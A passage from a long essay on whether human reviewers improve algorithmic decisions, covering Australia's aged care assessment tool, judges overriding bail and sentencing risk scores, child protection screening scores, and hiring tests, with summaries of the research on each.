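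Unlike the people in the Dutch case, who had discretion but thought they didn't, Australian aged care assessors know they have none. They visit or telephone an older person who wants help at home, ask about the person's health and daily life, and enter the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority. Since 1 November 2025 assessors have had to accept the funding level for continuing help at home.

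Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, including *Dot points on override*, show how officials explained the limits on overrides. The software still has an override button, but assessors may use it only to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home, not to move somebody from, say, level 3 to level 4. Officials planned to monitor how often each assessment organisation used the button and to raise any misuse when managing its contract. Assessors who found an error in the entries could ask for a correction. Staff were given a prepared answer in case someone asked how anyone could know the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer use clinical judgement. The suggested reply was that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

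Those assessments came from a trial in 2023. The department asked a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the data, and its review is among the released papers. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run a classification system for some time before letting it determine anybody's funding. It also said its opinion took into account the possibility that a person would still make the final decision. Its review did not cover whether the system was good enough to do without that person, so it did not endorse removing the override.

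HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could exercise clinical judgement over the results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant whose working group helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. HelloCare also says the override disappeared without announcement, but the department's papers include a script for telephoning assessment organisations on the eve of the change, so managers got a little warning.

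#### What the assessor is for

At a Senate hearing in 2026, independent senator David Pocock asked what the point was of having an official who is legally the decision-maker but can't change the decision. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, health department official Julia Atkinson answered that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the entries accurately describe the person. A complex assessment can take up to three hours.

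Assessors can also write notes in free-text boxes. The notes help them draw up a support plan afterwards, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Unlike in the earlier example, an assessor could have recorded the woman's remark that she was running short of insulin, but it wouldn't have affected her funding.

Under this arrangement, assessors still do the parts of the job in which they are most likely to notice suffering, but they can no longer respond to it with more money. Around a quarter of assessments take place by telephone, which makes suffering harder to notice. Assessors still control the entries, so one who thinks the algorithm will give a frail man too little could describe him as slightly frailer than he is, much as English juries valued stolen goods at 39 shillings to spare thieves the death penalty. There is no published evidence that assessors do this. If they do, some people are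 getting more than the rules allow, and the department's data make the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

#### Complaints and reviews

Motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses people and can progress very fast, became the best-known example of what can go wrong. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr described somebody with the disease who had difficulty with the tool when seeking more support. In June 2026, the government announced a separate priority route for people with the disease. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* says Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers see their clients often and may well be right, but they also earn more when a client's funding is higher.

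Monthly requests for a review rose about tenfold. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had finished with 606 of the 989.

| Outcome of the review request | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
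| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

Of the 224 requests in which the department clearly upheld or changed the decision, it changed 59%. That isn't the tool's error rate, because people who are content with a decision don't ask for a review. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they kept up that pace, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request. However, somebody who is 88 and ill may not have the energy to challenge a wrong decision by writing to a government department within 28 days. The rise in requests is also hard to interpret, because the whole home care programme, including what people have to pay, changed on the same day as the tool.

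It is also unclear how much a review can achieve. The department's papers say that the rules allow only the continuing home support level that the algorithm produces. A reviewer who thinks the level is too low would presumably have to find an error in the entries. This could correct a mistake about whether a woman can climb stairs, but it wouldn't fix a formula that gives too little support to everyone who can't.

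#### The department's defence

Greg Pugh, a senior health department official, told the Senate hearing that the old system gave assessors wide discretion, so people with similar needs received very different help. Assessors had approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level nationally, but up to 60% in some places. Some people received more funding than they needed, he said, and $4 billion in the old programme went unspent.

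*Noise* makes this argument, and it is a serious one. Unless residents were much sicker in the places with 60%, where people lived affected how much help they got. But a perfectly consistent tool can still give everyone one level too little help. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people later need, and suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would.

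The department has said that funding for aged care is limited, so if an assessor moves one person up a level, somebody else may wait longer, and the assessor has met only one of them. The volunteers who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list were in a similar position. Someone would therefore need to check how an override affects other people as well as the client, unless the government pays for the extra places.

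#### The Senate and the Ombudsman

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. According to Aged Care Insite, it would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. Assessors could therefore raise a result but not lower it. A prejudiced assessor could not use the override to cut a client's funding, but could still use it only for people they like. The bill would also require the department to explain in each decision notice how it had used the tool.

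*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Labor, the governing party, opposed the bill and that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a different form of human oversight. The bill has not become law. The government has since added a way to escalate complex cases. Assessors can change the entries in these cases, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

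The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the tool in October 2026. According to EconoTimes, the report found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and hadn't adequately explained how answers led to results. It also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. One was to give people a route to review, plain-language explanations, and access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

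The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, one of the department's officials had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official also noted that the rules set out only two of the algorithm's three layers. The missing layer is a set of equations for circumstances that make a case more complicated. Both descriptions of the tool are fair in their way, since people who have a formula may be able to understand it even if outsiders can't see it. The department published more information on 6 October, shortly before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but wasn't sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

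The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) had warned in April that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central issue. The Ombudsman nevertheless recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The recommendation is reasonable as a matter of fairness to individuals, but nobody has measured the error rate needed to show that it would improve results overall. The department replied that its trials and later assessments had informed the algorithm, and the Ombudsman answered that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool.

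In November a Senate committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee's interim report found that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people into hospitals and residential homes too early. The doctor who wrote the article adds that an override wouldn't fix the scoring. Clients whose assessors don't notice a mistake, or don't want to override the algorithm, would still get the wrong level of help.

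The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. As a fairly cheap test, the reviewers could ask assessors to write down the level they would choose before seeing the algorithm's answer, then have a separate panel of clinicians judge a random sample of cases without knowing which level came from the assessor and which from the algorithm. If the panel agreed with the assessors more often, that would support letting assessors override the algorithm again. The panel might instead find that assessors mostly wanted more support for clients they had met in person than for those they had only telephoned.

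## Courts and child protection: whether overriding a risk score helps

Many American judges see a risk score before they decide whether to lock someone up, and they can almost always override it, a power that Australia's aged care assessors lost. Child protection workers in some American counties have much the same freedom with scores that rate the danger to a child. Researchers have compared these people's decisions with what the scores alone would have produced. That evidence is unusually direct, but it doesn't give a simple answer, partly because people disagree about which overrides count as mistakes.

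### How a score reaches a judge

Most of the scores that courts use are weighted checklists. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that a defendant gets points for facts linked to later offending, usually age, gender and criminal record, and sometimes employment or housing. Cut-offs then turn the total into a label such as "high risk" and a recommendation. More complex methods add little. In one comparison, a rule that used only age and past failures to appear in court predicted future failures to appear about as well as machine learning that used 64 facts.

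A bail judge sees the score soon after an arrest and decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what terms. The judge mainly considers whether the person will miss court or commit a crime in the meantime. A sentencing judge sees the score after a conviction and may also consider how much punishment the person deserves and what would help them change.

Judges can disagree with a risk score with little effort. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the bail judge receives a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The judge also sees facts that the scores leave out, such as a description of the charge, before deciding. In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences.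 If the total is low enough, a tick on the cover page recommends an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. Virginia's judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the guidelines allow both the usual term and the alternative, so a judge can ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains 300. Researchers can count how many of the 700 missed court or committed a crime, but they can't know how many of the other 300 would have done so if released. If 100 of the 700 did either, the judge may have detained the 300 most dangerous defendants or 300 who would have done neither.

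Angelova and colleagues could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Depending on whether they assumed that all of them would have behaved well or all badly, the share of the city's judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Nearly all of the work in these studies goes into narrowing that range.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' release decisions with a program's. Defendants in New York City come before whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release was on record, and had a program pick out the riskiest for detention until it was releasing as few people as a stricter judge. They then compared the results with the stricter judge's.

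Their best-known simulation went further and let the program choose among all defendants. According to Stevenson and Doleac, it suggested that the program could cut crime by up to 24% without putting more people in jail, and could also narrow racial gaps. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law let bail judges consider. The researchers also had to assume that detained people would have behaved much like released people with similar records. If judges had noticed something worrying in the courtroom that wasn't in the records, the program would have done worse than it did in the simulation.

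The simulation had no judge overriding the program, but judges in Kentucky could depart from the recommendations they were given. A 2011 law there required bail judges to consider a risk score and made release without a money payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. We can't tell from her before-and-after comparison which of the judges' departures were wise, but it shows that giving judges a score isn't enough to produce the simulated gains. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made the same point in a later brief on Kentucky and Virginia, which the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) recommended.

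According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for differing regional trends, so part of the pattern may come from differences between counties.

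### Virginia's young defendants

Virginia introduced its score for non-violent offenders statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether reconvictions across the whole group then fell, compared with defendants whose offences or records made them ineligible for the score. They didn't try to estimate what each imprisoned person would have done if free. They counted crimes prevented by imprisonment as part of the effect, because a score is supposed to help judges lock up the right people.

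They also compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical. Those who narrowly qualified for a recommended alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score did influence judges, even though fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. Overall, it reduced time behind bars for low scorers and increased it for high scorers, leaving the total unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reconvictions within three years fell, as they should have if the score had helped judges choose better whom to lock up. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

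Leniency toward young defendants was at least part of the reason. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so defendants under 23 tended to get high risk scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. After courts began using the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' sentences also became 12% longer relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53% if judges had fully complied.

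About nine in ten of these convictions came from guilty pleas, which prosecutors often negotiate, so some of the leniency came from them. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the departures from the recommendations as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives", meaning that the judges and prosecutors may have had aims other than preventing crime.

### Mercy or mistake

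Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the view that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. The Virginia score is higher for younger defendants. A judge who follows the tradition will therefore repeatedly disagree with the score, even if it is right about the risk.

People can accept every number in the study and still disagree about whether the judges' overrides helped. Compared with full compliance, discretion kept about 11 more young defendants in every 100 out of jail or prison, relative to older defendants. Suppose a quarter of those 11 were later reconvicted, compared with 12% to 16% of all the non-violent defendants. Someone who wants sentences only to prevent crime would see about three failures. Someone who thinks young people deserve less punishment would see 11 fair sentences, even though about three of them led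 to a new offence and perhaps a new victim.

This also affects the case for replacing judges. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research, including the New York simulation, may have exaggerated how badly judges predict risk, because it counted deliberate leniency as a failure to see the risk. But the law gives a New York bail judge less latitude than a Virginia sentencing judge. A New York bail judge who releases a risky teenager out of kindness makes a legal error, though many people might prefer that to detaining the teenager.

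The leniency may not have been deliberate. The cover page shows only whether the defendant earned the tick, and a judge has to look inside the worksheet for the score. Some judges may not have known how strongly youth predicts reoffending. Courts could find out whether such leniency is deliberate by asking judges to write down their estimate of each defendant's chance of reconviction before passing sentence. A judge who puts a young man's chance at 40% and is still lenient is showing mercy, but one who puts it at 10% may be underestimating the risk.

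Even if judges were showing mercy to young defendants, Virginia could have done the same by telling its statisticians to leave age out of the score or by reducing the recommended sentence for everyone under 23. Leaving age out would have made the score less accurate, but either change would have benefited every young defendant. By contrast, in the courts where the score had the most influence, racial gaps in sentencing widened, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The judges still had one advantage over a rule, since they could also be lenient to a 24-year-old who was immature for his age.

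### The judges who beat the score

Bail decisions are a clearer test of judgement because they have fewer legitimate aims. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges know that the law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

The researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, so that they could separate being lenient from being worse at judging which defendants were risky. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

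This meant estimating how some detained people would have behaved if released, and the researchers again relied on the near-random assignment of cases. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%, extending the line suggests that a judge who released all of them would see about 12%. Angelova and colleagues made such estimates at many cut-offs. The results were similar when they drew the lines differently, or counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

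On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the score. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

By the break-even calculation, most of these judges overrode more good recommendations than bad ones. Without the overrides, defendants and the public would on average have faced fewer wrong decisions. But banning all overrides would also stop the judges who were improving on the score. It would be better to restrict only the others, though a court would need years of records to identify them, and might find it awkward to tell nine in ten judges that their overrides would be restricted.

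Ben Green and Yiling Chen found something similar in a laboratory experiment in 2019, before most of these field results. They asked people recruited online to predict whether real defendants would get into trouble before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. The score improved people's predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone, and people used it in ways that widened racial gaps. The participants had no legal training and nobody's freedom depended on their predictions, so the experiment matters less now that there are studies of actual judges.

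### One judge in Dane County

The only randomised trial of a bail score among these studies took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai and his colleagues showed a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, in a random half of cases and withheld it in the rest. Their first analysis, in 2023, found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

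In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the same team (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone, using 1,891 cases. In each case, the judge either released the defendant on a signature, with no deposit, or demanded cash bail. The team counted a decision as an error if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then behaved badly.

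Randomisation makes it possible to compare errors with and without the score despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 700 in each half on a signature. Without the score, 600 of those released behave well and 100 don't. With the score, 610 behave well and 90 don't. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would have behaved well if released, but that number should be about the same in both halves because defendants were assigned at random. So if 10 more of the well-behaved people went free with the score, about 10 fewer faced a needless demand for cash. With the 10 fewer bad releases, that makes about 20 fewer errors, even though the total number of errors in each half remains unknown.

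There was no such gain in the real data. The judge agreed with the recommendations more often after seeing them, in 75% of cases instead of 70%, but the error rate didn't measurably change.

The trial never used the score alone to decide, so the researchers could only put limits on how well it would have done. The limits were fairly narrow because the score was usually stricter than the judge when they disagreed. In the half of the trial where the judge didn't see the score, there were 284 disagreements. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, so researchers could see how that person behaved. Relying on the score alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly on many more people than the judge did, especially non-white defendants, and there was no clear sign that it would have prevented more misconduct.

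How much this favours the judge depends on how bad someone thinks each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime the threshold was 0.35, so the judge was clearly better unless a violent crime is more than about three times as bad as a needless demand for cash. Most people probably think it is much worse than that, and for them the data don't show whether the judge or the score is better. The score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

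The team also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to decide. It was also harsher than the judge. Newer models may behave differently.

This study and the mid-Atlantic one measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a score couldn't do worse than a judge just by being stricter. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Much of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from being less strict, and the county could get some of the same benefit by changing the formula that turns scores into recommendations. The trial also covers only one judge, who might have been among the skilled 10%. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the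 method based on interim data, not as the trial's final findings.

*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. This suggests that risk scores have changed court decisions less than either their supporters or their critics expected.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Workers on a child abuse hotline also have to guess what will happen, but their errors cause different harms. If they dismiss a report, a child may stay in danger. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and end with the child in foster care.

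Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child protection hotline workers a risk score in August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from county records, including those on earlier reports, criminal history and use of mental health services. The first version predicted whether a child would be reported again if nobody investigated, and whether the child would go into foster care if somebody did. Workers saw the higher of the two predictions on a scale from 1 to 20. For the highest foster care scores, they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated.

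Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made the database return zeros for certain facts. A family with a long history could therefore appear to have none. Researchers would not be allowed to create such errors on purpose, so the fault gave Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues an unusual chance to see whether workers would catch them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

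Workers were better at overriding scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. But they also sent one in 57% of the cases that the tool mistakenly flagged for compulsory investigation, a little below the 66% for all flagged cases.

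A recalculated score can still be wrong about a family, so a worker whose decision agreed with it wasn't necessarily right. But the outcomes of investigations give the workers' decisions some independent support. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was lower than the recalculated one, compared with 15% of the others.

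De-Arteaga and her colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records, which showed the missing history, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without one. An agency with high staff turnover could therefore gradually lose the people best able to notice a faulty score.

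### Racial gaps with and without discretion

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) originally estimated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children in Allegheny County would have been 20 percentage points if the tool alone had decided, with every child scoring 15 or more investigated. Under the workers, the gap was 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

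| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers avoided a large gap that the simulated policy would have produced. But that policy would have led to investigations of 58% of all children, many more than the workers investigated, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in Dane County. With a higher cut-off, the tool alone might have produced a smaller gap.

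The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. The tool alone was right more often than workers using it in the original analysis (51.0% to 46.5%), but less often in the corrected one (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They also doubt that accuracy means much here, because an investigation can lead to the foster care placement that the tool predicts, and because workers are mostly thinking about whether a child is safe now rather than trying to predict placement.

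Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They used records from 2010 to 2020 to compare workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Reports about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely than reports about white children to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about half. By their measures, errors fell for both Black and white children.

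Two of these three researchers helped design the tool, which is a reason for some caution, though the article appeared in a refereed journal. Their results are compatible with Cheng's. Workers with the tool seem to have treated Black families more equally than either the workers or the tool would have alone. But the improvement over the old system came mostly in high-scoring cases, where the county had made an investigation the default. So some of the gain came from pushing workers strongly towards investigating, while still letting them refuse.

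### Two trials with children's outcomes

The best evidence for combining people with a score comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's chance of going into foster care within two years. The chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. Nobody had to use the score, but teams looked it up in at least 73% of cases.

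Grimon and Mills largely avoided the missing-outcome problem by using hospital records, since a child who breaks an arm goes to hospital whether or not an investigator has visited. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, each a possible sign of abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. That result only just met the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.046), and several of the separate measures met it only when the researchers restricted the sample to children reported in the first year, which they hadn't planned in advance. The effect may therefore be real but smaller than 21%.

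With the score, the teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so their improvement didn't come from following it. The score summarised a family's past but not the new allegation, and the teams' notes suggest that having this summary left them freer to discuss what had changed. A family with a long history might get a high score for an allegation that wasn't abuse, and a child with no history might get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse. A team that had both the score and the allegation could tell these cases apart.

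The social workers may have done better than most of the bail judges because they had important information that the score lacked, and because they had to reach a unanimous decision with several colleagues instead of deciding alone.

The trial compared workers with and without the score, so it mainly tested whether the score helps workers, not whether workers protect anyone from the score. To study that protection, Grimon and Mills simulated a system without workers, because a real one would have been illegal and impractical. They estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have, and better than they would have under a rule forcing them to investigate every high-scoring family. That makes the workers a safeguard in the sense used here, though the evidence is weaker than what the trial itself provides. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides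 little evidence about race.

A newer trial also had encouraging results, but apparently for a different reason. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and offered them more services, with little change for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps didn't widen. The score seems to have helped because supervisors focused on the children it rated highest, which the Colorado teams didn't do. Fewer reports is a good sign, but reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer lived with the parents people had been reporting, and the count doesn't include any harm caused by the separation.

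### Where compassion might come in

None of these researchers measured what anyone felt. A prosecutor who offers a 20-year-old a light sentence may pity him or may just want to finish the case quickly. In child protection, it isn't obvious whether a more compassionate worker would close the file out of sympathy for an exhausted mother or open it out of concern for her baby.

The closest thing to evidence is a survey in which Angelova and colleagues asked the bail judges what they considered before setting cash bail. The judges who beat the risk score gave much more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could pay. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, and less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The other judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which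 another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. This resembles the effect of a football defeat on Louisiana's judges, though fear is a more likely explanation here than disappointment.

The skilled judges seem like the people Nussbaum had in mind, who notice what matters about a person. Both groups overrode the score about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the skilled judges weren't simply more lenient. But a judge can know that an untreated addict is likely to miss court without feeling anything for him, and judges' survey answers may describe how they would like to be rather than how they are.

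The Allegheny workers' motives are also unclear. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) describes one worker who looked through a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker may have been forgiving the parent, or just making a sensible judgement about what was relevant.

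There is better evidence that fear of blame discourages leniency. Many Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, yet the average sentence for rape fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, though they couldn't confirm this.

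Kentucky provides stronger support. Judges there already had risk predictions before the 2011 law, which added explicit recommendations in some cases. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the predictions themselves hadn't changed. Albright thinks the recommendations affected decisions by reducing judges' liability for mistakes. If so, some Kentucky judges had been willing to let people go home but wanted to share the responsibility, and the recommendations allowed them to do so.

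Elections push judges the other way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so jailing more people in those weeks seems to have done little for public safety.

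## Hiring and dismissal: whether human reviewers correct automated choices

Hiring has the same problem of missing outcomes as bail. A recruiter who rejects an excellent applicant will probably never find out, and the applicant seldom learns the reason. Recruiters also have less fear of blame to make them careful than judges, whose decision to release someone dangerous may be reported in the news. It is a little easier to discover what reviewers did in dismissals, because dismissed workers know at once that they have lost their jobs and often talk about it.

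### Where software enters employment

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that companies use "matching" people to jobs to describe several different decisions. A program may search a database for candidates, check whether they meet the stated requirements, predict who will reply to a message, or recommend whom to interview. Newer systems built on language models can also read interview transcripts and search the open web for candidates.

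A person usually makes the final choice, but only among the candidates left after software screening. If 400 people apply and the software puts 30 at the top of the list, a recruiter who carefully reads only those 30 applications has not reviewed the rejection of the other 370. In a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder, 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review.

Software can also set people's pay and end their jobs. Uber's software calculates drivers' pay for each trip, and there are far too many trips for people to check each one. In 2019 the news site *The Verge* published documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where a system tracked how fast each person worked and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said that supervisors could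 override the system, as they can with many systems in this field, but that doesn't show how often they did.

### How recruiters choose without help

Human recruiters are not a neutral standard for judging the software. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 such applications to 108 very large American companies. The gap was smaller, at about 9%, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of it.

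Dominik Hangartner, Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler (2021) tracked recruiters' searches on a Swiss job platform. People from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer contacts than otherwise similar Swiss candidates. The gap was up to a fifth larger just before lunch and at the end of the working day, when recruiters spent less time on each profile. The lunch effect is smaller and more plausible than the one in the Israeli parole study.

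So an employer that removes recruiters may also remove some discrimination, depending on what replaces them. Software trained on recruiters' past choices may repeat the same discrimination.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is the most careful study of overrides in hiring. It uses records from 15 companies that employed people in the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies had started giving applicants an online test of their personality, thinking skills and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Employers encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating alongside the CV and interview, but let them hire whomever they liked.

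Offices began using the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This matters to employers in this line of work because they pay for several weeks of training, and half of the people who left did so within 99 days.

Managers sometimes made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. They may have known something good about the applicant that the test missed, or they may have been prejudiced or mistaken. Among managers in the same office with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed about 6% less time. If managers usually made exceptions because they knew something the test missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better staff. The test also helped less in offices that made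 more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about a quarter in an office with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% in one whose rate was one standard deviation higher.

The records didn't include job offers, so if all the green applicants had found better work elsewhere, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Green applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired in a later one also stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants initially chosen over them. Managers didn't seem to be choosing faster workers who would leave sooner, since frequent exceptions weren't associated with higher output per hour at the companies that recorded it.

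By the override arithmetic, these managers overrode too many good recommendations. They had little chance to learn from these mistakes because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues didn't assign discretion at random, and they warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs with complicated tasks.

They also measured success from the employer's side. Suppose a manager feels sorry for a man with a red score who has been out of work for a year, and hires him. He leaves after ten weeks. The company has lost what it spent on training him, but he has earned ten weeks' wages and has a recent job to put on his CV. But another applicant with a green score, who might have stayed for months, missed out on the job. Nobody asked the managers whether they ever hired out of kindness. If they did, they helped applicants they had interviewed at the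 expense of others.

### Following a biased recommendation

The hiring test was informative, so overruling it was often a mistake. People who want a human in the process usually worry more about software that discriminates, and hope that a decent person will refuse to follow it.

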